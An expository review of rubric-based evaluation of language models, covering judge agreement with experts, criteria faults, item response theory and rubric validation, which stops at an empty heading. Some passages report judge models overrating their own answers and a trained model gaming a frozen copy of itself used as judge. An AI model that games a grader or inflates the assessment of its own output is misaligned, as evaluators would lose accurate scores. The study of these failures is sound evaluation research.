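Breaking a broad criterion into smaller ones doesn't necessarily add facts to the rubric. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 tasks that require expert-level research reports, separates splitting criteria from adding facts. A panel of experts wrote 101 detailed rubric items that apply to every report. For each task, a specialist also wrote guidance that lists what a good report should include, as statements the judge can check.

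Five judges scored 45 reports that human experts had also rated. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the judges' and experts' scores, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among the judges. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance.

| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.63 | 0.46 |
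| Broad dimensions | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Broad dimensions and 101 detailed items | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| All of these and expert guidance | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The 101 items didn't bring the judges closer to the experts, even though experts had written them. The same items apply to reports on physics and history, so they can't contain the facts that either report needs. The guidance can contain those facts, and adding it improved both measures. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 45 reports.

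Han and colleagues adapted the tasks from difficult exam questions that came with answers and explanations, which the specialists studied before writing this guidance. On a new research question, even an expert might not know what the correct report should conclude. Han and colleagues also didn't test guidance written by a model with the same answers and explanations, so the result shows that the knowledge is valuable, but not that only a person could have written it down.

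### The cost of specific criteria

A precise criterion can reject a good answer that its author didn't anticipate. The paracetamol rubric requires a limit of 8 tablets, or 4 g, so it would fail an answer that recommends a cautious maximum of 3 g. A better criterion would be "gives a daily limit of no more than 4 g", which still rejects an overdose but allows safer advice.

Specific criteria can also demand details that an answer doesn't need. Farrow and colleagues break down RubricHub's criteria for the hard medical questions and report that 73% of the fact-checking criteria were met by neither the correct nor the false answer. That figure may be too high, because the breakdown lists no criterion that only the false answer met, yet the false answer scored higher in 19% of the pairs. Even so, correct answers clearly failed many of these criteria. The rubric could often still rank the two answers,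 but it would give the correct one a low score.

Reference answers have the same problem. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human evaluators on Korean legal questions. The judge graded against the official answer and wrongly failed 10.8% of responses, but wrongly passed only about 0.9%. Many of the wrongly failed responses gave correct details that the short official answer left out. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges can't remove a mistake they all make because their shared reference is incomplete.

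A reference answer can help a judge when there is only one good answer, but it can hurt when there are many. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested both cases. On 500 pairs in which a correct answer repeated the reference, the judge's accuracy, averaged over correct and false answers, was 91.9% with the reference and 64.5% with neither the reference nor background information. But when the judge checked sentences against an article, adding a reference answer raised the share of correct sentences it wrongly rejected from 31% to 70%.

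A rubric writer can reduce this problem without making the criteria vague again. Tkachenko and colleagues have their generator apply an "inverse test", under which it shouldn't write a criterion that a response could fail despite reaching the correct answer by another method. They also warn against requiring a fact that the responding model can't access, because such a criterion rewards inventing the fact and penalises admitting that it is missing.

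## How much of the error comes from the model that applies the rubric?

Changing the model that applies the rubric (the judge) can move a score by 25 points out of 100, even when the criteria and responses stay the same. On some expert-written rubrics, though, good judges agree with an expert about as often as a second expert does. Good criteria don't eliminate judging errors. Even with human-written criteria, the best judge on RubricBench chose the wrong response in about 15% of pairs.

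### Agreement with experts on fixed criteria

Akyürek and colleagues had three judges and two experts mark whether responses to 101 PRBench tasks met each expert-written criterion.

| Who marked the responses | Average kappa with experts | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

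If passes and fails were equally common, a kappa of 0.6 would mean that two experts disagree on about one criterion in five, so no judge could fully agree with both. The two better judges agree with an expert as well as another expert does, but a judge's mistakes may all lean toward a pass instead of partly cancelling out.

The results for *ResearchRubrics*, where nine experts marked 303 research reports, are less reassuring. The judges' macro F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts, about 20 points higher than with three, but Sharma and colleagues put even that range 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people. They reduced three verdicts to two by counting "partially satisfied" as a fail, so some of the extra agreement comes from removing a distinction. The change also lowered the score of Google's research agent from 67.7% to 61.5%, though the three agents they tested stayed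 in the same order.

High agreement shows that people and judges apply the criteria in the same way, not that the criteria are right. Suppose the solicitor's rubric for the tenancy deposit wrongly gave the landlord 60 days to protect the money instead of 30. Two experts and a judge could agree perfectly on which answers say "60 days" and still fail every correct answer. Kappa could also be high if the rubric left out a requirement.

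### Most mistakes are in the disputed cases

An average over all criteria can hide how badly judges do on the difficult ones. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 verdicts on whether a response met a criterion that people had written or checked. Four models marked each response against its full checklist, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then reconsidered the remaining criteria one at a time. Cases on which they now agreed went into the easy set. For the others, two reasoning models reviewed the four models' arguments, and a case went into the hard set only if those two agreed.

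Pan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on criteria that should pass and criteria that should fail, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy cases and 56.0% on the hard ones. On the hard cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. OpenAI's o3 did best at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that set the labels. When people checked 160 labels, they agreed with 85%, so some of the apparent errors are probably wrong labels.

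These figures overstate how often judges fail in ordinary use. The 1,452 hard cases are about 7% of a pool of 20,685 criteria, and the researchers had removed the criteria on which the models agreed from the start. Newer judges may also do better. But 7% is enough to matter if it includes the criterion that separates two good responses.

The choice of judge also affected overall scores. Three judges graded the same responses from a small Qwen model. When they read the full checklist at once and gave verdicts without reasons, GPT-5.1 gave the responses 55% and GPT-4o gave them 80%. When they graded one criterion at a time and explained each verdict, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. A published score of 70% therefore means little unless the reader knows which judge produced it and how that judge graded.

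### When judges are stricter than experts

GPT-4o's high score is consistent with the common worry that judges are too generous, but a judge's instructions can also make it too strict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had machine-learning experts grade AI-written research plans for 100 goals. A model had extracted the grading criteria from published papers, and the experts rated 84% of these criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

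The three AI judges agreed with the expert majority 89% to 98% of the time when it said that a plan failed a criterion, but only 22% to 49% of the time when it said that the plan passed. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was between 0.10 and 0.25. The published rates imply that a majority of the experts passed about 80% of the criteria, while a majority of the judges passed fewer than 30%.

The judges and the experts applied different standards. The judges had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as giving enough detail and avoiding needless cost, and a single violation meant a fail. The experts tended to pass a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The low kappa therefore shows that the same written criteria can produce very different scores, not that the judges misread the plans. A project leader might well prefer the judges' standard.

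A simple formula shows what such errors do to a total. Let *s* be the share of equally weighted criteria that a response really meets, *a* the rate at which the judge passes unmet criteria, and *b* the rate at which it fails met ones. Then

$$\text{expected score} = s(1-b) + (1-s)a$$

The table applies this to two cases. For the lenient judge in Zhu's test, *a* was 10.4% and *b* was 0.1%. The second case is the majority verdict of Goel and colleagues' strict judges on the trained model's plans. If the experts were right, *a* was about 3% and *b* about 65% for that verdict.

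| Criteria really met | Score from the lenient judge | Score from the strict judges |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.29 |

Both would still rank the better response first. But the strict judges would shrink a 30-point gap to 10, so chance would be more likely to reverse the order, and a pass mark of 0.8 would reject every response. The formula also assumes that the judge treats every response alike.

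### Simple and complex graders

Giving the judge more structure might reduce these errors. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report from April 2026, Dev, Paskov and colleagues compared simple and complex automatic graders with expert scores on four sets of tasks. The simple method sends the judge the whole rubric in one request and asks for a score. One complex method has a model split the rubric into weighted subcriteria, another checks a list of required items one by one, and a third has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

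| Task | Whole rubric at once | Split into criteria or items | Rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 |
| Spotting harmful answers | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 |
| Biology questions | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 |
| Ordering DNA online | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 |

The simple method was best or nearly best every time, but its main reported advantage, 9 to 25 percentage points, is over older or smaller baseline graders, not over the complex methods. Dev and colleagues tested only five models, all older and none a reasoning model.

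A rough comparison suggests that the rubric affected the error more than the judge did on harmful answers, but less on the biology questions. On harmful answers, the five judges' errors ranged from 0.098 to 0.146 with the original rubric. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five had an error of almost exactly 0.437, which suggests that the new rubric was at fault. On the biology questions, errors with the original rubric ranged from 0.120 for GPT-4.1 to 0.263 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Rewriting the rubric changed GPT-4.1's error by less than 0.01.

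Pan and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% when it checked one criterion at a time and 70.4% when it read the full checklist. But their criteria were already separate items, whereas Dev and colleagues had a model invent subcriteria for a rubric that experts had applied as a whole, which changed the standard as well as the procedure. The biology questions give the fairest comparison because their required items were already separate. Checking those items one by one helped the three weaker judges and slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, though most of the differences were small enough to be chance. An evaluator with a weak judge and a long list of criteria has the most to gain from checking each criterion separately.

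### How judges misapply correct criteria

A judge can mark a response as failing a requirement and still prefer it. For example, when comparing two answers about chest pain, it may note that one never mentions emergency services but still choose that answer for its better explanation of the possible causes. This can happen whenever the judge picks the winner itself, as on RubricBench. The judge may also give a minor criterion about tone more weight than the rubric's author intended. Preference accuracy doesn't show how common these mistakes are, because it can't separate them from wrong verdicts on individual criteria.

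Evaluators can prevent reweighting by collecting a verdict on each criterion and calculating the total in code. HealthBench does this and doesn't show the judge the weights. But as Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, a fixed sum doesn't account for criteria that matter only if the response meets another one first. For example, an answer might say that the landlord had no duty to protect the deposit and then correctly state the penalty for not protecting it. A fixed sum would give credit for the penalty, even though the tenant would conclude that it didn't apply.

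The rubric's wording causes other errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), model judges and people interpreted absolute phrases such as "entirely accurate" differently. That phrase doesn't specify whether one trivial slip rules out the top level. One judge seldom gave the top level for factual accuracy, although the human raters often did. In five other cases, all five judges gave the top level for coherence when people had chosen the level below.

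*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a criterion alone, without the response, predicts the judge's verdict better than chance. Some wording may push judges toward a pass or a fail, but a perfect judge would produce the same pattern if some criteria were harder to meet than others. For example, most responses will pass "uses plain words" and fail a criterion about an obscure drug interaction. The finding is a reason to test the wording of criteria, but it doesn't prove bias because the study doesn't establish a cause.

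### When one model writes, answers and judges

The errors so far come from a judge that is independent of the response. If the same model writes and judges a response, the response and the judgment may contain the same mistake. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that judged their own and each other's responses. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a response contains commas or code passes a test. They measured how often each judge wrongly marked failed criteria as met, then divided the rate for its own responses by the average rate for unrelated models' responses. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

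On the programming tests, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares small numbers. GPT-5 writes good code, which may have made its mistakes harder to spot, but its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups when the responses were grouped by difficulty. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were further above it than chance would explain.

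Even a modest bias toward its own responses can matter when a judge scores models of similar quality. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of the unmet criteria in another model's response and 15% in its own. If both responses actually meet 60% of the criteria, the other model's response will score 0.64 and the judge's own will score 0.66.

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found larger effects. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, the smallest Gemma model overrated its own responses by nearly 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by between 4 and 5. The Llama and Claude models didn't prefer their own responses. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. However, the reference verdicts came from a vote of five models, not from physicians. If GPT-5 correctly credited its answer with a merit that the five missed,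 the measure would count that as bias. The five models can also share a model family's bias, which would hide some of the self-preference.

In Goel and colleagues' training experiment, the judge shared a blind spot with the model it scored. They trained a model to write research plans and used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The copy's scores kept rising, but after about 120 training steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The copy rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude rated them as less so. Experts who read plans from step 100 preferred the trained model's overall in 70% of comparisons, but thought them more feasible in only 36%.

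If a model also writes the rubric, the same error can enter there too. Suppose three models write the rubric, answer the question and judge the answer, and each has a 10% chance of using the same wrong deadline of 60 days for a landlord to protect a deposit. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three make this error, giving the wrong answer full marks, is 0.1%. If one model does all three jobs, the chance can be as high as 10%. Real models learn from much of the same text, so using three of them will give less protection than this calculation suggests.

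No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested in isolation whether rubrics favor answers from the model family that wrote them. Pombal and colleagues kept the criteria fixed, so they did not vary who wrote them. A suitable experiment would have people and two model families write rubrics for the same prompts, have both families answer the prompts, and have a model from a third family score the answers. If each family's answers gained more from its own rubrics than from the other family's, that would be evidence of this effect. Comparing both families' rubrics with the human-written ones would show how far each departs from an outside standard.

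*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in high-stakes fields, recommends a judge that is at least as capable as the model that wrote the answer and comes from a different family. These conditions address only part of the problem because they don't restrict who writes the rubric. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote of five judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, however, a varied panel didn't improve accuracy, possibly because its members made the same mistakes.

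An evaluator can check whether two judges make errors on the same outputs by testing them on a sample that experts have marked. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1% of outputs. If both are wrong on 6%, the second judge adds little protection. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports separately how many correct outputs pass and how many flawed ones fail, which shows whether a judge is too lenient or too strict.

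## How can a rubric be checked before its scores are used?

An evaluator can find many faults in a rubric by reading it closely. Other faults appear only when judges apply the rubric to sample responses. A rubric can pass both checks and still produce rankings that experts would reject, so it also needs a comparison with human rankings. That comparison takes the most effort, so it makes sense to first fix the faults that the other checks reveal.

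### Reading the rubric for known faults

*RIFT* (2026), by Qi, Dickens and colleagues, classifies the ways a rubric can fail. Three experts critiqued 85 human-written and model-written rubrics over four rounds, revising their categories until further rubrics revealed no new kind of fault. The current version has nine categories, up from eight in an earlier version. It splits one category into "misaligned" and "rigid", adds poor weighting, and drops "low signal", which covered rubrics that give nearly equal scores to answers of very different quality. Low signal is hard to confirm without scoring some answers.

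| Fault | What is wrong | Example, adapted from *RIFT* |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Nothing defines a word such as "clear" | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact but has nothing to check it against | The totals for 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't list them |
| Non-atomic | One criterion combines several requirements | A single 10-point criterion wants a summary to be accurate, concise and engaging |
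| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the prompt asks for | The user wants a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Rigid | The rubric demands more than the prompt does | Code that reads a data file must use one particular library |
| Redundant criteria | Several criteria reward the same thing | "Clear writing" and "clarity of prose" each earn 5 points |
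| Hackable | Padding can earn full marks | A recommendation needs ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | The rubric scores a different task | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor criteria outweigh the main one | In a decision memo, the filename earns 5 points and the right recommendation earns 1 |

With the eight-category version, three annotators agreed on 87% of labels, and their average kappa was 0.64. They agreed least about whether a rubric was misaligned or rigid, because they had different thresholds for calling a rubric too strict.

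To find missing criteria, Qi and colleagues advise listing everything the prompt requires and checking that a criterion covers each item. This would catch the missing subject line, but a reader who doesn't know the law would still miss the penalty in the tenancy deposit example.

### Asking a panel which criteria are essential

A criterion can be clear and easy to check but not matter. The content validity ratio (CVR), which C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975, measures how far a panel agrees that a criterion is essential. If *n<sub>e</sub>* of the *N* panelists call it essential,

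$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

If four of five panelists call a criterion "essential", the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. Three of five gives 0.2, and two of five gives −0.2. The ratio ranges from −1, when no panelist finds the criterion essential, to 1, when all of them do. In the chest-pain rubric, the criterion about emergency services would probably get 1, while the one about plain words might get a negative ratio.

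The "expert panel" in *RIFT* was GPT-5.5 rating the criteria in the role of five different experts. For each task, a model wrote one-line profiles of the five experts without seeing the rubric. The panel for a review of emergency heart cases, for example, included a paramedic, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor. The five ratings aren't independent because they all came from one model, so a ratio of 1 may only mean that the model gave the same answer five times.

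Qi and colleagues repeated part of the test with three models from Anthropic and Google. When the researchers damaged the criteria, these models' ratings fell by about as much as GPT-5.5's had. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model, but human specialists might give different ratings.

### Do the weights match the importance of the criteria?

Once a panel has rated the criteria, an evaluator can compare those ratings with the weights, which *RIFT* does with three figures. One is the correlation between weights and content validity ratios. Another is the share of the total weight that belongs to core criteria, meaning those with a ratio above zero. The third is the share of the score that a response keeps if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. For a core criterion with weight *w* in a rubric with total weight *W*,

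$$\text{share kept} = 1 - \frac{w}{W}$$

Suppose the daily limit in the paracetamol rubric has a weight of 1 and all the weights add up to 20. An answer that gets only the limit wrong still scores 95%, even though it recommends an overdose. Raising the limit's weight to 10 without changing the others would lower that score to 19/29, or 66%.

In 60 expert-written rubrics, an answer that missed the most important criterion would also keep 95% of the score on average. Any rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria gives the same figure, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the experts chose poor weights. But a pass mark of 90% can't guarantee that an answer meets the most important criterion. An evaluator who needs that guarantee can add a rule that fails any answer missing that criterion. *RIFT*'s weight measures don't cover such rules, or the negative weights that HealthBench and PRBench use.

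Qi and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.195 between the weights that experts gave to rubric criteria and a panel's ratings of how necessary those criteria were. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could assess, the experts tended to give more points to criteria that the panel considered less necessary. They couldn't assess the other 12 rubrics because the panel had given all the criteria in each one the same rating.

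Because the panel was simulated, this disagreement doesn't show that the experts were wrong. A correlation just below zero also counts as backwards, and chance can easily produce one when a rubric has few criteria. The finding is a good reason to ask the people who wrote those ten rubrics about their weights, but not to reverse the weights automatically.

### Can these measures identify a fault?

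Qi and colleagues made eight damaged versions of each of the 60 expert-written rubrics, which covered professional documents and command-line computing tasks. Each version had a different type of fault. To create an ungrounded criterion, for example, a model removed the reference values and sources but still required the judge to verify the facts. The researchers then calculated 17 signals for each rubric, including the average CVR, the number of criteria, their relevance to the task and how much they overlapped.

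A simple classifier using these signals identified the fault correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a frontier model asked directly and the 12.5% expected from random guessing among the eight types. They tested weighting separately because changing a weight doesn't change the criteria's text.

The classifier's 18-point lead doesn't show that it would do better in practice, because the comparison favored it. The classifier used the differences between each damaged rubric and its clean original, while the model asked directly was given only one rubric. An evaluator checking a new rubric has no clean original either. The clearest sign of missing criteria, for example, was that the rubric had become shorter, by about seven criteria on average, and an evaluator without the original wouldn't know how long the rubric should have been.

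The individual signals are still informative. Making criteria hackable, rigid or misaligned sharply lowered the average CVR, and the measure of overlap rose only when the researchers added redundant criteria. Merging criteria made the rubric worse but raised the average relevance of its criteria, because a bundled criterion covers more of the task. A developer who trains a rubric generator to maximize average relevance could therefore end up with bundled criteria that are hard to score.

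Ungrounded criteria barely changed any signal. The largest standardized change was 0.32, compared with 2.83 for hackable criteria. This makes sense because almost any panel will call "gives the correct daily limit" essential, even if the criterion doesn't state the limit. So a high CVR doesn't protect against coarse criteria that let plausible false answers pass, and someone has to check the criteria for missing details such as the limit.

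Qi and colleagues point out that real rubrics often have several overlapping faults, which should make each fault harder to identify than in this experiment.

### What pass rates reveal

The simplest check that uses sample responses is to see how often they meet each criterion. Luan, Sun and colleagues used this check in *FinResearchBench II* (2026) to choose criteria for financial research reports. They took 104 questions from users of a financial research service and collected a report on each question from each of ten AI products. Language models then wrote 14,450 candidate criteria based on those reports.

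Three judges applied every criterion to all ten reports on its question. The researchers kept only the 3,687 criteria on which the judges agreed for all ten reports. They then removed 1,056 that every product passed and 31 that every product failed, because these didn't separate the products. This left 2,600 criteria.

Removing the uninformative criteria widened the gap between the best and worst pass rates from 26 to 36 percentage points. This made the ranking of the products easier to see but no more accurate, because their order didn't change.

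A criterion that every response passes may still be worth keeping. If every chatbot now tells people with crushing chest pain to call emergency services, a criterion that requires this advice would still catch a future version that stopped giving it. A criterion that every response fails may be unreasonable, or it may describe something that today's systems can't do, so an evaluator should read it before deciding whether to remove it.

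Requiring unanimous judges can also eliminate good criteria by chance. In *CalibratedRubric* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues work out how quickly this happens. If each of *K* judges independently makes a mistake with probability *ε* on each of *M* responses, the chance that a criterion survives is

$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)^K + \varepsilon^K\right]^M$$

If three judges each have a 4.5% error rate, they agree on one response about 87% of the time, but on all ten responses only about 25% of the time. That is close to the share of criteria that survived in *FinResearchBench II*. With 20 responses, the same calculation predicts that about 6% would survive. Chen and colleagues found that the share would probably fall more slowly in practice, because some criteria are easier to judge than others.

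One study scored each rubric criterion by (1 + *A*)/(2 + *M*), where *M* is the number of responses judged and *A* is the number on which all the judges agreed. With ten responses, agreement on nine gives 0.83, and agreement on eight gives 0.75. The study's strictest setting kept criteria that scored at least 0.80.

On a set of legal tasks, this filter raised the judges' kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Some of that gain is expected because removing disputed criteria leaves the easier ones. The disputed criteria may also be important. When Luan and colleagues ran one judge three times on the same reports, its verdicts varied on 10.0% of criteria about insight and 6.9% of those about following instructions. A filter for agreement will therefore tend to remove a slightly larger share of the criteria about insight.

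Chen and colleagues' filter needs at least three judges, because with only two, the level of agreement can't show whether the problem is a weak judge or an unclear criterion.

### Difficulty and discrimination

A pass rate doesn't show which responses passed. If half of the responses meet a criterion, they could be the better half, the worse half or a random mixture. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the quality of the responses and the properties of the criteria together. In the two-parameter version, the probability that system *i* meets criterion *j* is

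$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the system's ability. The difficulty *b<sub>j</sub>* is the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination *a<sub>j</sub>* is how sharply that chance rises with ability. If *a<sub>j</sub>* is 2, a system one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time and a system one unit below it passes 12% of the time. If *a<sub>j</sub>* is 0.5, the pass rates are 62% and 38%, so a single verdict is much weaker evidence of which system is better.

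The information a verdict gives about a system is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the system's chance of passing the criterion and *a* is how sharply the criterion separates weaker systems from stronger ones. If *a* is 2, this value peaks at 1 for a system with an even chance of passing and falls to about 0.08 for one that passes 98% of the time. A criterion that works well for weak systems can therefore be almost useless for strong ones.

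This quantity differs from the criterion's weight. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that points set how much a criterion should count, while item response theory measures how much its verdict reveals about overall quality. Advice to call emergency services should count heavily even if every system gives it and the criterion therefore can't distinguish between them. Yazdani and colleagues also trained a network to predict difficulty from the prompt and the criterion's text. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of only 0.38 to 0.48 with the difficulty they measured, so predicting difficulty from the text alone isn't a good substitute for trying the criterion on responses.

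Chen and colleagues used the theory to choose a small set of informative criteria. For financial questions that called for a decision, 49 chosen criteria ranked the systems almost as the larger pool did, with a correlation of 0.95. It took 131 randomly chosen criteria to reach the same correlation. The smaller set requires much less judging, but its ranking was compared with one from other criteria in the same pool. If the whole pool rewards confident writing over correct analysis, the 49 criteria will too. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't restore a requirement missing from the pool.

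Small samples are a serious problem for this kind of analysis. A school exam may have thousands of test takers, but the financial data covered 15 systems. In five of the six datasets that Chen and colleagues analyzed, a simpler statistical model that gives every rubric criterion the same discrimination did better on both measures they used to compare models. Their results are therefore better evidence for shortening a rubric than for rating the discrimination of any one criterion.

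Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable results for individual items, and even for rankings, when there were few AI models or their abilities had an unusual distribution. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites their finding that 30 test takers are too few to estimate item properties well, and follows their advice to simulate data from the fitted model and check whether the analysis recovers the values used to simulate the data.

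An evaluator with only a few systems can correlate the results on one criterion with the total score on all the others. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used this method on 30 test scenarios with seven models, and the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.95. A simpler check, the strong–weak edge, compares how often a stronger model's responses pass a criterion with how often a weaker model's do.

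A negative correlation means that responses with high scores on the rest of the rubric tend to fail this criterion. The criterion may be wrong, but if the rest of the rubric rewards headings, length and politeness, the one criterion about emergency services could have the negative correlation even if it is sound. These statistics are informative only if the criteria mostly measure the right thing, so an evaluator should read a criterion with a poor result before deciding whether to delete it.

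### Damaging a good answer on purpose

Software developers can check their tests by inserting a bug into a working program and seeing whether any test fails. *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, called mutation testing, to rubrics. A model compared the better and worse responses in 1,000 pairs and listed the defects in the worse ones. The researchers turned these defects into 201 reusable instructions for damaging an answer, such as keeping the conclusion but making one step of the reasoning invalid.

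To test a rubric, one model writes a reference answer and another makes a copy with one defect. A check confirms that the defect is present and makes the answer worse. The judge then scores both versions. If neither the total nor any single criterion's score falls by a set amount, the researchers repeat the scoring three times and take a majority vote before deciding that the rubric misses the defect.

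In the paracetamol example, an evaluator could change "8 tablets" to "12 tablets" in a correct answer. The changed answer should then fail the criterion about the daily limit. *Mubric* would count the error as detected if that criterion's score fell far enough, even if the total score hardly changed. An evaluator who will use only the total score should check how much the total falls.

Planting errors in answers is one of the most direct ways to find out whether a rubric lets plausible false answers pass. Farrow and colleagues planted clinical errors in HealthBench answers, and *RubricRobustness* reversed and deleted sentences. But the method finds only the kinds of errors that somebody thinks to plant. A reference answer written by a model can also be wrong before any error is planted. If it wrongly recommends 12 tablets, changing the number to 8 would improve the answer, but a model checking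 the change might make the same mistake and confirm that the answer got worse. A specialist should therefore check the reference before errors are planted in it.

The judge's verdicts also vary by chance. Scoring the undamaged answer several times shows how much its score can differ without any defect. Another control is to reword the answer without changing its meaning, because a good rubric shouldn't penalize the new wording.

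### Comparing scores with expert rankings

None of these tests directly shows whether better answers get higher scores. To check this, experts can rank some responses without seeing the rubric, and the evaluator can compare their rankings with the rubric's scores. The responses must be ones that nobody used to write or revise the criteria, because otherwise the rubric may have been fitted to those answers.

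*JudgmentBench* (2026), by Yang, Chen and colleagues, shows why this test is worth the expense. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write excellent, good or intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks. Then 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, either scored the answers with expert-written rubrics or chose the better of two answers.

| Measure | Expert-written rubrics | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
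| Correlation with the intended order, after combining judgments | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual comparisons that favored the intended better answer | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rubric scores barely reflected the intended order of the answers, even though experts had written and reviewed the rubrics and lawyers had applied them. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, the two answers received the same score. Many of these criteria probably described content that all three kinds of answers included. A pass-rate check might have revealed this before the lawyers spent time scoring.

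The difference is smaller for individual comparisons than for the combined rankings, because combining many judgments cancels out much of the lawyers' disagreement. The intended order is also an imperfect standard, because the excellent answers were usually longer. The researchers had lawyers compare new pairs with the lengths reversed, and estimated that about 66% of the preference advantage above chance was associated with length. Longer legal work may be more thorough, but some lawyers may just have preferred longer answers.

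The comparison with experts needs enough responses to be informative. If a rubric picks the experts' choice in 70 of 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and with 400 pairs at the same rate it is about 4.5 points. A small sample can expose a rubric that is no better than guessing, but it can't reliably show that one good rubric is slightly better than another.

If the scores will have a pass mark, the evaluator also needs to know whether they are too high or too low. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) recommends using a small set of human-graded answers and measuring both error and ranking instead of correlation alone. It also notes that a rubric written before anyone sees students' answers can omit common partly correct methods. The rubric's author can add those methods after reading some answers, but the final test then needs answers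 that weren't used to revise the rubric.

### Testing again after an edit

A small change to a rubric's wording can make a judge less accurate even when the edited rubric passes standard validation. *When Rubrics Backfire* calls this rubric-induced preference drift. The researchers made natural-looking edits that kept the criteria. A judge using the edited rubrics did as well as before on the benchmark, but its accuracy in a target domain fell by up to 27.9%. Models trained on the judge's preferences acquired the same bias.

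The 27.9% fall is the largest, so it doesn't show the effect of a typical edit. But a large loss in one field may barely change the average. Suppose a validation set has 900 general questions and 100 medical ones. If accuracy on the medical questions falls by 20 points and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only 2 points. An evaluator who plans to use the rubric for medical answers should report the medical result separately.

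### An order for the checks

The procedure below puts the cheaper checks first, because any later change to the criteria means repeating the expensive ones.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the criteria against the prompt and look for the nine *RIFT* faults | Vague, bundled, repeated or overly strict criteria, and stated requirements with no criterion | Requirements that neither the prompt nor the reader mentions |
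| 2. Have a specialist check each fact and number against a source | Wrong or outdated criteria | Errors on subjects that no criterion covers |
| 3. Ask a panel which criteria are essential, without showing the weights, then compare the two | Unnecessary criteria, backwards weights, and serious failures that cost too little | Missing criteria, or mistakes that the whole panel shares |
| 4. Have at least three judges score responses from weak and strong systems | Criteria that don't separate responses, that judges apply differently, or that better responses fail | Whether the rubric as a whole rewards the right qualities |
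| 5. Add one error at a time to answers that a specialist has approved | Known kinds of errors that don't lower the score enough | Kinds of errors that nobody planted |
| 6. Compare the scores with expert rankings of new responses in the intended field | Whether the rubric and judge together put answers in the right order | Which criterion caused a wrong ranking, or how the rubric will work in another field |
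| 7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 after changing the rubric or the judge | Losses of accuracy that the change caused | Losses in fields that the test responses don't cover |

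## What do such checks find in rubrics written by experts?

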